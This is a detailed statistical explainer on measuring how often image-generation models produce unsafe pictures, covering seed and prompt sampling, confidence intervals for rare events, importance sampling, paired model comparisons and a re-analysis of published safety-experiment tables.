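| 10 | ±0.28 points | ±0.91 points |
| 50 | ±0.12 points | ±0.88 points |

More seeds can make the interval for the fixed list as narrow as desired, but the interval for the population never gets narrower than about ±0.87 points, because extra seeds provide no information about prompts outside the list.

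With ten seeds, the first column gives a range of about 24.5% to 25.0% for FLUX.1 Dev's rate on the I2P prompts under the same settings and judge. The second column gives a wider range, about 23.8% to 25.7%, for the rate on a population of prompts from which the I2P prompts are a random sample.

But I2P's prompts came from keyword searches, so they are not a random sample of what people ask image generators to draw. Using other keywords could easily change the rate by more than a point, and neither interval includes that uncertainty. Adding more prompts from the same searches would narrow the second interval without making the list more representative. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, a developer would need a random sample of real users' prompts.

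Even for a fixed list, it is better to cover all the prompts before repeating any. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the variance of an estimate based on a random subset of a benchmark. If we apply its formula to I2P with 4,703 images in total, generating one image for every prompt gives an interval of ±0.87 percentage points. Generating two images for each of a random half of the prompts gives a wider interval, ±1.23 points, because the other half is missing. The paper's own measure includes a type of noise that only repeats can reduce, but a simple share of unsafe images does not include that noise.

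Fixing the seed makes a result easier to reproduce but hides the variation between seeds. Wang calls this approach brittle because it works only for exactly the same model.

### When one prompt needs many seeds

Estimating p_i, the probability that a given prompt produces an unsafe image, requires many seeds. If p_i is 0.3, the usual normal approximation gives a 95% interval of about ±28 percentage points with 10 seeds and ±9 with 100. Narrowing it to ±5 takes about 320 seeds.

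Schramowski and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion associates some nationalities with nudity by generating 100 images per prompt, using prompts such as "japanese body" for 50 countries. Japan had the highest share of nude images, over 75%, compared with an average of 35%. Ten images per country would have been far too few. Even if every country had a true rate of 35%, there would be a 73% chance that at least one had seven or more nude images out of ten, assuming independent results. With 100 images, a share of 70% would be almost impossible by chance.

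To test whether a model could still draw certain objects, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* generated 500 images for each of ten objects, always with the prompt "an image of a" followed by the object's name. A classifier recognised a church in 73.8% of the original model's church images. The sampling error is about ±4 points, but the result applies only to that wording, and a prompt describing a church in more detail could have a very different rate.

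Many seeds are also necessary to find prompts that rarely fail. The chance that K independent seeds all give safe images is (1 − p_i)^K:

| Unsafe probability (p_i) | Missed by 10 seeds | Missed by 16 seeds | Seeds for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | below 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 3% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 44% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 85% | 299 |

With ten seeds, a prompt with a p_i of 5% produces no unsafe images about 60% of the time. Running all of I2P with 59 seeds per prompt would take about 277,000 images. At the speed Friedrich and colleagues reported, generating and judging them would take around 50 GPU-hours. Tang and colleagues needed four to five seconds per image with Stable Diffusion XL on an older type of graphics card, and at that speed generation alone would take about 350 hours.

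The judge's errors may then be a bigger problem than the computing time. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe images at random, 45% of prompts that produce only safe images will have at least one of their 59 images flagged. Someone would have to check the flagged images to find the prompts that really fail.

Researchers can generate fewer images by starting with one seed for every prompt and adding more only for prompts of special interest. If they choose prompts because their first image was unsafe, they should leave that image out when estimating p_i. For a prompt with a p_i of 0.3, the estimate from nine new images would average 0.3, but including the unsafe image that led to the prompt's selection would raise the average to 0.37.

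## What few or no unsafe images can show

Suppose a study generates one image for each of 1,000 prompts and the judge flags none of them. The observed rate is 0%, but a model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would produce this result about 37% of the time. Tests with harmless prompts or well-defended models often end with only a few flagged images, which makes the usual formulas for the margin of error unreliable.

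### Why the usual interval fails

For n independent images with an observed rate of q̂, the usual 95% interval is

q̂ ± 1.96 × √[q̂(1 − q̂) / n].

If no image is flagged, q̂ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. With one flagged image in 1,000, the interval runs from −0.10% to 0.30%. The formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so a study that happens to find too few unsafe images also underestimates its standard error. At a true rate of 0.1%, intervals from 1,000 images contain the true rate only about 63% of the time instead of 95%.

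The bootstrap has the same weakness because it can only draw labels the study observed. If every label is "safe", every resample has a rate of zero and the interval has no width. Resampling whole prompts doesn't help. With one flagged image in 1,000, about 37% of resamples contain no flagged image, and the interval's upper limit is about 0.3%, which is too low.

### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

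The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, calculates the standard error from each candidate value of the true rate instead of from the observed rate. It keeps every value of q for which q̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors. Solving for q gives the two limits:

[q̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(q̂(1 − q̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For nine flagged images in 1,000, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.009 + 0.0019 ± 1.96 × 0.00314) / 1.0038, or 0.47% to 1.70%. If no images are flagged, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), or 0.38%, where n is 1,000 and z is 1.96.

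The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If the judge flagged x of n images, the limits q_L and q_U are the solutions of

P(x or more flagged images, if the true rate is q_L) = 0.025

P(x or fewer flagged images, if the true rate is q_U) = 0.025.

Suppose x = 9 of n = 1,000 images are flagged. A true rate of 0.41% would produce nine or more flagged images 2.5% of the time, and a true rate of 1.70% would produce nine or fewer 2.5% of the time, so the interval is 0.41% to 1.70%. When x is zero, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

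| Flagged of 1,000 | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 1 | −0.10% to 0.30% | 0.02% to 0.56% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 9 | 0.31% to 1.49% | 0.47% to 1.70% | 0.41% to 1.70% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, so it is usually a little too wide. The Wilson interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but can do so less often for some rates. Choosing between them matters much less than avoiding the usual interval.

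### The rule of three

When no image is unsafe, only the upper limit is of interest, and there is a shortcut for it. The chance that n independent images are all safe is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and using the fact that ln(1 − q) is close to −q for small q gives

upper limit ≈ −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n.

For 1,000 safe images, the limit is 0.3%. A model with that rate would have a 5% chance of producing 1,000 safe images in a row. The limit is lower than Clopper–Pearson's 0.37% because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) give the limit for any confidence level as −log(α)/n, where α is the accepted risk of error and n is the number of images. They trace the argument to medicine, where a trial with no cases of a side effect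 doesn't show that the risk is zero.

The rule also gives the number of images a study needs. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, a study must generate 3,000 images and find no unsafe ones. To show that it is below one in a million, the study needs three million images, which would take around 560 GPU-hours at the speed that Friedrich and colleagues reported for generating and judging images. The judge would also have to flag almost no safe images as unsafe.

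Finding nothing under several conditions doesn't show that the conditions are equivalent. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026), a small language model completed none of 256 tasks that varied in several ways. The paper says this doesn't show that the variations have no effect, because the model failed even the easiest versions. Similarly, two image models that each produced no unsafe images in 1,000 could have true rates of 0.01% and 0.2%.

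### Harmless prompts in *No Safe Dose*

Friedrich and colleagues ran the same 1,000 harmless prompts through seven models that differed only in their training images. Each model generated one image per prompt, so no correction for repeated seeds is needed. The intervals are calculated from the published counts.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share of training pictures | Flagged of 1,000 | 95% Wilson interval |
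|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0% | 12 | 0.7% to 2.1% |
| 8 million | 1.2% | 9 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 8 million | 5% | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 8 million | 9.6% | 5 | 0.2% to 1.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 6 | 0.3% to 1.3% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 15 | 0.9% to 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 14 | 0.8% to 2.3% |

Friedrich and colleagues concluded that unsafe training pictures have no measurable effect on the images generated from harmless prompts. The counts of unsafe images show no trend with the unsafe share of the training pictures. The lowest and highest counts both come from models with a 9.6% unsafe share, so that share can't explain the difference between them. If all seven models had the same true rate and the runs were independent, the counts would differ at least this much about one time in five.

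The paper reports no significant pairwise differences, with all p-values above 0.6. This is correct for the three models named in that sentence, which had 12, 9 and 10 flagged images, but not for all pairs. Comparing the models with 5 and 15 flagged images gives a p-value of about 0.04 in Fisher's exact test, though one such result is unsurprising among 21 possible pairs.

A test with 1,000 prompts per model could easily miss a moderate difference between two models. If one model had a true rate of 1% and the other 2%, the difference would be statistically significant less than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,300 prompts per model. With 1,000 prompts, the second model's rate would have to be about 2.7% for the test to detect the difference that often.

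On adversarial prompts, the model trained on 5% unsafe images produced unsafe images 1.54 times as often as the model trained on none. The same proportional increase on harmless prompts would raise the rate from 1.2% to about 1.85%, or by 0.65 percentage points. The observed difference was −0.2 points, with an interval of about −1.1 to 0.7, so the results from these two models alone don't rule out such an increase. The low count of unsafe images from the model trained on eight million pictures, 9.6% of them unsafe, makes such an increase less likely.

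If most of the flags are false alarms, as Friedrich and colleagues believe, the test provides even less information about truly unsafe images. The rate of such images could double from 0.1% to 0.2% and add only one flag to a count of about ten. The seven models produced 71 flagged images in total, so a person could check them all in a few minutes. Friedrich and colleagues share the images and labels with researchers who apply for access.

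### No unsafe images from 1,000 prompts with ten seeds each

Suppose a study draws 1,000 prompts at random from a large population, generates ten images for each and finds no unsafe images. Applying the rule of three to all 10,000 images gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the rate of unsafe images. The rule assumes the images are independent, but images from the same prompt tend to get the same label.

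Treating each prompt as a single observation avoids the problem. None of the 1,000 prompts produced an unsafe image in ten tries, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%, for the any-of-10 rate.

The same limit applies to the per-image rate, because the per-image rate can never be higher than the any-of-K rate. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* defines both rates in a way that makes this easy to prove. For each prompt, the per-image rate uses the average of the K labels, and the any-of-K rate uses the largest. An average can't exceed the largest value:

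(b_i1 + b_i2 + … + b_iK) / K ≤ max(b_i1, b_i2, …, b_iK).

Averaging over all prompts shows that the observed per-image rate is never higher than the observed any-of-K rate. The same holds for the true rates, because the chance of at least one unsafe image in K tries for prompt i, 1 − (1 − p_i)^K, is never smaller than p_i, the chance on a single try. Any upper limit for the any-of-K rate is therefore also an upper limit for the per-image rate.

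The 0.3% limit can't be lowered without an assumption about how alike the images are. If 0.3% of the prompts in the population always produce unsafe images and the rest never do, a sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 5% chance of containing none of the bad ones. In that case, even a thousand seeds per prompt would produce no unsafe images.

The table gives the limits as unsafe images per million, for users whose prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. The middle row uses the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5, the value that fitted several earlier tests.

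| Assumption about images from one prompt | Upper limit for the per-image rate | Expected unsafe images per million |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03% | at most 300 |
| Beta-binomial with ρ = 0.5 | 0.10% | at most about 1,000 |
| None | 0.3% | at most 3,000 |

The data can't show which row is right. If every image is safe, the labels don't vary, so they give no estimate of ρ. A value of ρ from another test may not apply, because rare failures could be concentrated in a few unusual prompts or spread thinly over many.

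With one image from each of 10,000 different prompts, the study could have put an upper limit of 0.03% on the per-image rate without any assumption about ρ. One image from each of 1,000 prompts would have been enough for a limit of 0.3%. With the other nine seeds per prompt, the 0.3% limit also applies to the chance that a user who tries a prompt ten times gets at least one unsafe image.

The 0.03% limit is valid if the study estimates only the average rate on its own 1,000 prompts and draws new seeds for every image. The chance of 10,000 safe images is then the product of (1 − p_i)^10 over all prompts, where p_i is the chance that an image from prompt i is unsafe. For a given average p_i, this product is largest when all the p_i are equal, because a geometric mean can't exceed an arithmetic mean. Differences between prompts therefore lower the chance of seeing no unsafe images.

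The same approach works if there are a few unsafe images. If three of the 1,000 prompts produced at least one, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the any-of-10 rate is 0.06% to 0.87%. Every affected prompt has at least one unsafe image in ten, so the per-image rate is at least a tenth of the any-of-10 rate and at most equal to it. The per-image rate is therefore between 0.006% and 0.87%. This range is wide, but it doesn't depend on ρ.

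### The worst prompt that still looks safe

A low average doesn't mean that every prompt is safe. When Friedrich and colleagues generated 16 images for each of 256 prompts, about 147 prompts produced no unsafe image. For one prompt chosen before the test, 16 safe images give an upper limit of 17% for its unsafe probability. The limit for the worst of the 147 prompts must be higher, because with more prompts it is more likely that at least one unsafe prompt produced 16 safe images by chance.

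Colombi and colleagues study this problem for things like genetic mutations that haven't appeared in any patient so far. For M categories and n observations of each, a simple upper limit for the most common unseen category is

log(M / α) / n.

This is the rule of three with the 5% risk of error divided among M categories. It is an approximation for large n, so with only 16 seeds it is better to solve (1 − p)^16 = 0.05 / 256 directly, which gives 41%. So with 95% confidence, none of the 147 prompts has an unsafe probability above 41%. M must be 256, not 147, because the results determined which prompts were in the safe group. Colombi and colleagues warn that correcting only for the unseen categories makes the limit too low, although they also derive valid, tighter limits that use the data.

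### Importance sampling

Direct sampling requires a very large number of images when a single prompt has a tiny probability of producing an unsafe one. For n images and an unsafe probability p, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million images. Importance sampling needs far fewer because it draws from a modified model that produces unsafe images more often, then corrects the estimate for the change.

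Let f(y) be the probability that the original model produces output y, g(y) the probability under the modified model, and b(y) the judge's label. With n outputs from the modified model, the estimate is

[b(y_1) × f(y_1)/g(y_1) + … + b(y_n) × f(y_n)/g(y_n)] / n.

The weight of an output y is the ratio f(y)/g(y). The estimate is correct on average because g(y) cancels when we sum g(y) × b(y) × f(y)/g(y) over all outputs. The result is the sum of b(y) × f(y), which is the probability that the original model produces an unsafe output.

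Suppose the original model produces an unsafe image once in 10,000 outputs and the modified model does so half the time, with each unsafe output 5,000 times as likely as before. Each unsafe output then has a weight of 1/5,000. Among 500 outputs from the modified model, about 250 are unsafe, so the estimate of the original model's rate is (250 / 5,000) / 500, or 0.0001. Its relative standard error is about 4.5%. Sampling 500 outputs directly from the original model would produce no unsafe images 95% of the time.

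In practice, the factor isn't the same for all unsafe outputs. If the modified model produces more nudity but less gore, the few gory outputs have very large weights. Most runs contain none of them and give an estimate that is too low, while the occasional run that contains one gives an estimate that is far too high. If the modified model can't produce gore at all, the estimate leaves it out.

### Tests on language models

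Language models suit this method because they generate text one token at a time and give the probability of each token. Multiplying these probabilities gives f(y) and g(y) exactly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) used importance sampling to estimate how often random inputs lead to a particular next token. Several 2026 papers instead kept the prompt fixed and estimated how often the model's random sampling leads to a rare output, which corresponds to estimating p_i for an image prompt.

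Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling. A question counts toward the second figure if even one of its 10,000 answers is judged harmful, so very rare judge errors could inflate it.

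To build the modified model, Angell and colleagues added a vector to the original model's internal activations, which made harmful answers more likely. They also mixed in the original model's token probabilities to keep the weights from becoming too large. Their estimates of these probabilities matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. Harmless-looking changes to a question's wording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the probability for a paraphrase.

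The method needs examples of harmful outputs to build the vector, which are hard to find when they are very rare. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training the modified model on a substitute signal, such as the probability of a particular word at each position. They tested this approach mainly on events like "this word appears in the text", for which they could calculate reliable reference probabilities down to one in a billion.

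For words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples of 50 tokens for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. Direct sampling needed about 92 million samples. The method used about 950 times less computing than direct sampling, even including the training of the modified model.

For more common events, the training takes more computing than it saves. When Yang and colleagues estimated how often three words appear in a given order, the method used about 35 times less computing than direct sampling for a probability of about one in 800,000, but almost 60 times more for a probability of 0.26%. These experiments used small models and artificial events. They show that the estimator can work at such low probabilities, but not that it would find every way a model can cause harm.

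In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample rare outputs without training a modified model. They repeatedly cut a generated story at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours rare scores, such as very low readability. They then combine runs that favour rare scores to different degrees to estimate the probability of those scores under the original model. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this approach worked well for more common events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

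### Splitting a rare event into steps

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a modified model, but it does need a score that shows how close an output is to being unsafe. It sets a series of rising thresholds, with the last one marking the unsafe event, and multiplies the chances of getting from one to the next:

P(unsafe) = P(reaching level 1) × P(reaching level 2, given level 1) × … × P(reaching the last level, given the one before).

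*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies this method to neural networks with randomly disturbed inputs. It starts with ordinary random samples and sets the first threshold low enough for many of them to pass. Those that pass are the starting points for the next level, where small random changes to them produce new samples that still meet the threshold.

Six levels with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 independent samples per level, or 6,000 in total, the relative standard error would be about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18 million samples for the same precision. Real runs need more than 6,000 because samples made by small changes resemble each other, and many changes are needed to make them nearly independent.

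### What a version for images would need

No one appears to have published an estimate of this kind for unsafe images. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest method, developed for diffusion models in science. The method starts with many samples of pure noise and steers them towards the rare event at each denoising step. Each sample has a weight that corrects for the steering. When the weights become too uneven, the method copies samples with high weights and drops those with low ones. The final weights of the samples that reach the event give an estimate of its probability.

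The estimate is correct on average even if the steering is poor, but poor steering makes it vary more. Subedi and colleagues tested the method on a mathematical toy problem and on a climate model, where they estimated the probability of extreme heat and drought in the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. For probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the method was 9 to 1,413 times faster than direct sampling.

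Applying this method to unsafe images would require a sampler that adds fresh random noise at every step. A diffusion model doesn't directly give the probability of a finished image, so the method compares the probabilities of each step with and without steering. This comparison is impossible if the sampler adds no noise after the start, as with DDIM in its usual form. Some more complex samplers that add noise don't work either. Switching to a suitable sampler could change the unsafe rate, so the estimate would apply only to the new settings.

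For samplers without added noise, splitting could work on the starting noise instead. Researchers would generate images from random starting noise, keep the noise that produced the images with the highest judge scores, change it slightly and generate new images from it. Mixing the old noise with new noise in the right proportions keeps it normally distributed. But every small change requires generating a complete new image.

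Both approaches need a judge that gives a graded score, since a yes-or-no label can't show that one safe image is closer to being unsafe than another. NudeNet's confidence scores might be suitable, but a search for high scores will also find harmless pictures that confuse the detector. The result would still be a valid estimate of how often the judge flags an image, but at a rate of one in a million, most of those flags could be false alarms. People would therefore need to check the images that contribute most to the estimate.

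## Comparing two models on the same prompts and seeds

Most studies test whether one model is safer than another, or whether a defence has lowered a model's unsafe rate. The difference between the two rates is often easier to measure precisely than either rate alone, because both models can run on the same prompts. A list with unusually many violent prompts raises both rates, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of that error.

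### Differences prompt by prompt

A paired comparison starts from the difference for each prompt:

d_i = (unsafe share of prompt i on model A) − (unsafe share of prompt i on model B).

The estimated difference between the models is the mean of these values, d̄, and its standard error is

SE = √{[(d_1 − d̄)² + (d_2 − d̄)² + … + (d_N − d̄)²] / [N(N − 1)]}.

In this invented example, both models generate ten images for each of six prompts:

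| | Unsafe images per prompt | Rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10, 9, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 48.3% | 17.0 points |
| Model B | 9, 8, 4, 2, 0, 0 | 38.3% | 16.0 points |
| Difference | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 10.0 points | 2.6 points |

If the rates came from two unrelated sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be √(17.0² + 16.0²), or about 23 points, and a gap of 10 points could easily be sampling error. The paired standard error is nine times smaller because pairing removes most of the variance between prompts. The unsafe shares range from 0% to 100% across prompts, but the differences between the two models range only from 0 to 20 points.

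Miller gives a formula that links the paired error to the two separate ones:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B,

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. In the example, r is 0.99, which is higher than most real pairs of models would reach. With equal standard errors and an r of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but this appears to be a slip, because the formula gives one half.) Miller recommends publishing the difference, its standard error and the correlation. With the correlation, readers can calculate the paired error themselves.

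### Overlapping intervals

Two models can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test. Suppose the judge flags 20% of model A's images and 24% of model B's, with one image from each model for each of 1,000 prompts. The 95% intervals, 17.5% to 22.5% and 21.4% to 26.6%, overlap. But even without pairing, the difference is 4 ± 3.6 percentage points, which excludes zero.

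With pairing, the interval's width depends on how many prompts get different labels from the two models. If 70 prompts are unsafe only on B and 30 only on A, the difference is 4 ± 1.9 points. If the numbers are 180 and 140, it is 4 ± 3.5 points. Each model's unsafe rate is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the rates can't tell how strong the evidence is.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues reported two rates with overlapping intervals, 16.82% ± 1.15 after removing the "unsafe direction" from the encoded prompts and 15.43% ± 1.11 after removing a random one. If the within-prompt correlation (ρ) is 0.5, the difference for the 256 test prompts alone is about 1.4 ± 1.1 points. Removing the unsafe direction may therefore have made the output slightly less safe on these prompts. This supports the paper's conclusion that it didn't help, but a result for prompts in general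 would require the difference for each of the 256 prompts.

### What a shared seed adds

Miller's formulas for language models assume that the two models' random errors on a given question are unrelated. A comparison of image models can be more precise if both models start from the same noise. If both draw a soldier asleep with one seed and wounded with another, their labels will agree more often than chance, and some of the variation between seeds will cancel out of the difference between their unsafe rates, along with variation between prompts.

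The table shows 95% intervals for the difference between two models with unsafe rates near 20%, each tested on 1,000 prompts. It assumes a ρ of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' unsafe probabilities. The last row also assumes that sharing a seed gives the two models' labels a correlation of 0.5 within each prompt.

| Design | One image per prompt | Ten images per prompt |
|---|---|---|
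| Different prompts for each model | ±3.5 points | ±2.6 points |
| Same prompts, different seeds | ±2.7 points | ±1.4 points |
| Same prompts and same seeds | ±2.1 points | ±1.2 points |

Extra seeds help more when comparing two models on the same prompts than when estimating a single rate. Going from one image per prompt to ten narrows the confidence interval by half if both models get the same prompts, compared with about a quarter if they get different prompts. Pairing removes most of the variation between prompts, so variation between seeds makes up more of what is left.

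### When the same seed gives a different picture

Separately trained models can produce similar images from the same noise. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared seven models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*. They used samplers that add no noise after the initial noise. Even for the least similar pair of models, about 70% of the image pairs passed a strict similarity test.

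The match was weaker for Stable Diffusion. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 starting noises with the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse" and a looser similarity test. Versions 1.3 and 1.4, which were both trained further from version 1.2 on the same data, matched 63% of the time. Versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 matched each other less than 21% of the time. Images made from different noise almost never matched. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) also found that Stable Diffusion versions produce more similar images with a shared seed than with different seeds.

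These scores measure appearance, not safety. For example, some images from version 1.3 were mirror images of those from version 1.4, and a judge would probably label both the same way. A study has to compare the labels to find out how much shared seeds help.

A shared seed is most likely to help when one model is a lightly fine-tuned version of the other, and it becomes less useful as the models' training data diverge. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) attributes much of the similarity between models' images to the average image and patterns of variation that their training sets share. When a dataset was split so that these statistics differed, the resulting models produced much less similar images from the same noise.

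The two models' latents must also be the same size. At 512 × 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion 1.x starts from a latent with 4 channels of 64 × 64 numbers, while Stable Diffusion 3 uses 16 channels. The same seed therefore produces a different amount of starting noise for each model, and there is no reason to expect matching pictures.

Two models can have latents of the same size and still not be fully compatible. *InstantFusion* (2026) describes an experiment with Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, whose latents have the same dimensions. Stable Diffusion 3 began a picture of a cup, and each of the other models was used to finish it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 did so seamlessly, while FLUX.1 kept the cup and the rough layout but introduced local defects. Because the second model received a half-finished picture, the experiment doesn't show how similar two pictures would be if both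 models started from pure noise.

If the sampler adds noise at every step, both models also need to receive the same added noise. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, tested small models that generate faces in 250 steps. Images from two runs had an average similarity of 0.91 (1 means identical) when the runs shared all the added noise, and 0.02 when they did not. With the same added noise, sharing the starting noise as well raised the similarity only from 0.89 to 0.93.

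With such a sampler, both models must draw the same random numbers in the same order. Changing the step count or the size of the latent breaks the match, even if the seed is the same. These face models had no text prompts, so the effect may be weaker in a text-to-image model, where the prompt also determines the picture.

When the two models' images for the same seed no longer match, sharing seeds gives about the same precision as using different seeds on the same prompts. Researchers can therefore share seeds by default and use the per-prompt differences to estimate any gain in precision.

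### One seed for every prompt

Both models can share the same set of seeds, but using one seed for all prompts can cause problems. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* found that some seeds gave better or worse images across thousands of prompts, as measured by FID, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the best of 1,024 seeds had an FID of 21.60 and the worst 31.97, and the ranking was similar on a second set of 10,000 prompts.

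Suppose a study uses one seed for 1,000 prompts, and that seed tends to produce greyscale pictures, in which the judge often misses blood. The measured unsafe rate will be too low for many prompts. If the seed affects both models equally, the error cancels when one model's rate is subtracted from the other's. If only one model produces greyscale pictures, an effect of the seed will look like a difference between the models.

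A better design gives each prompt its own seeds and uses those seeds for both models. Prompt 1 could use seeds 1 to 10 on both models, prompt 2 seeds 11 to 20, and so on. The comparison stays paired, and an unusual seed affects only one prompt.

### Training the model again

A paired comparison can show that one set of model weights is safer than another. Showing that one training method is safer than another takes more evidence, because training is random too. The training seed usually sets the initial weights and the order of the data, so repeating the same method with a new seed gives a different model with a somewhat different unsafe rate.

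*The MultiBERTs* (2021) proposes a method for comparing training procedures, based on copies of the language model BERT trained with different seeds. Its "Multi-Bootstrap" accounts for the randomness of training as well as the limited number of test examples. For image models, this means resampling both training runs and prompts. Generating more images from one run doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

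*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) shows how large the effect can be in language models. It fine-tuned each model five times with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe in the same way and found that results varied between runs by about twice the usual error bar.

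### Five training seeds and five generation seeds

*No Safe Dose* contains a rare experiment of this kind for image safety. Friedrich and colleagues trained their model five times on data without any images labelled unsafe and five times on data with 1.21% unsafe images. Each of the ten models then generated 10,000 images with each of five generation seeds. The result is a table of 25 unsafe rates for each kind of training data. These are the averages over the generation seeds:

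| Training seed | 0% unsafe training images | 1.21% unsafe training images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 17.2% | 21.8% | 4.6 points |
| 137 | 14.5% | 21.6% | 7.1 points |
| 314 | 19.1% | 21.6% | 2.5 points |
| 789 | 18.4% | 21.9% | 3.6 points |
| 1331 | 19.3% | 22.0% | 2.7 points |
| Mean | 17.7% | 21.8% | 4.1 points |

The models trained on 1.21% unsafe images had almost the same average rate each time, while the rates of the others differed by up to 4.8 points. In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues attributed 54.5% of the variance in the 0% condition to the training seed, 23.2% to the generation seed and 22.2% to the remaining variation. In the 1.21% condition, the shares were 6.1%, 49.8% and 44.1%, but the total variance was much smaller.

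In the 0% condition, the training seed is the largest source of variance under both methods below, but its exact share depends on the method. Dividing the variance of the five training-seed averages by the variance of all 25 rates reproduces the published 54.5%. A standard analysis of variance on the same numbers gives about 45% for the training seed, 19% for the generation seed and 35% for the rest.

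The published 95% interval for the 0% condition is 16.7% to 18.8%. The 25 rates have a standard deviation of 2.68 points, and 1.96 × 2.68 / √25 gives ±1.05 points, which matches the published interval to within about 0.1 points. This calculation treats the 25 rates as independent, but they come from only five trained models. If training happens to produce an unusually safe model, all five of its rates are low.

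Using only the five training-seed averages avoids this problem. Their standard deviation is 1.98 points, so the standard error is 1.98 / √5, or 0.89. With five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives an interval of about 15.2% to 20.2%, more than twice as wide as the published one. The same method gives 21.6% to 22.0% for the 1.21% condition.

The main finding still holds, because these two intervals don't overlap. Pairing the models by training seed gives a difference of 4.1 points, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.5, and all five differences have the same sign. The size of the effect is much less certain. With one training seed and one generation seed, the difference could be anywhere from 2.0 to 10.4 points.

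### Two problems with the table

The printed table probably contains a copying error, because its first row matches its first column in both conditions. The row contains the rates for training seed 42 and the column those for generation seed 42, so apart from the cell they share, the rates should come from different models and different images. Independent runs would almost never agree to the first decimal place in all eight cases. The revised version of November 2026 has the same table.

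Leaving out the first row and column removes the doubtful numbers, whichever set is wrong. The remaining four training seeds give 17.9% for the 0% condition and 21.7% for the 1.21% condition. The paired difference is 3.8 points, with an interval of about 1.0 to 6.6, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the repeated numbers.

Some of the remaining rates are also hard to explain. In the 0% condition, the model with training seed 137 had a rate of 19.9% with generation seed 314, but 13.5% to 14.0% with the other three generation seeds outside the doubtful column. Independent noise in 10,000 images would cause differences of only about half a percentage point, and the other three models' rates did not jump with generation seed 314.

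The November revision also added an experiment that found closer agreement between training seeds. Friedrich and colleagues retrained models with training seeds 42 and 137 and tested them on 4,000 prompts at several points during training. After 100,000 steps, the two models trained without images labelled unsafe had rates of 15.62% and 15.60%. In the 5 × 5 table, the averages for the same two seeds are 2.7 points apart. For models trained on 1.21% unsafe images, the new rates were 19.98% and 19.70%.

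The near-perfect agreement at 0% is probably partly luck. Each rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the same two models were 1.8 points apart at the previous checkpoint, after 87,500 steps. Two training runs are also too few to estimate reliably how much results usually vary. Still, the new experiment suggests that the 5 × 5 table may overstate the effect of the training seed in the 0% condition.

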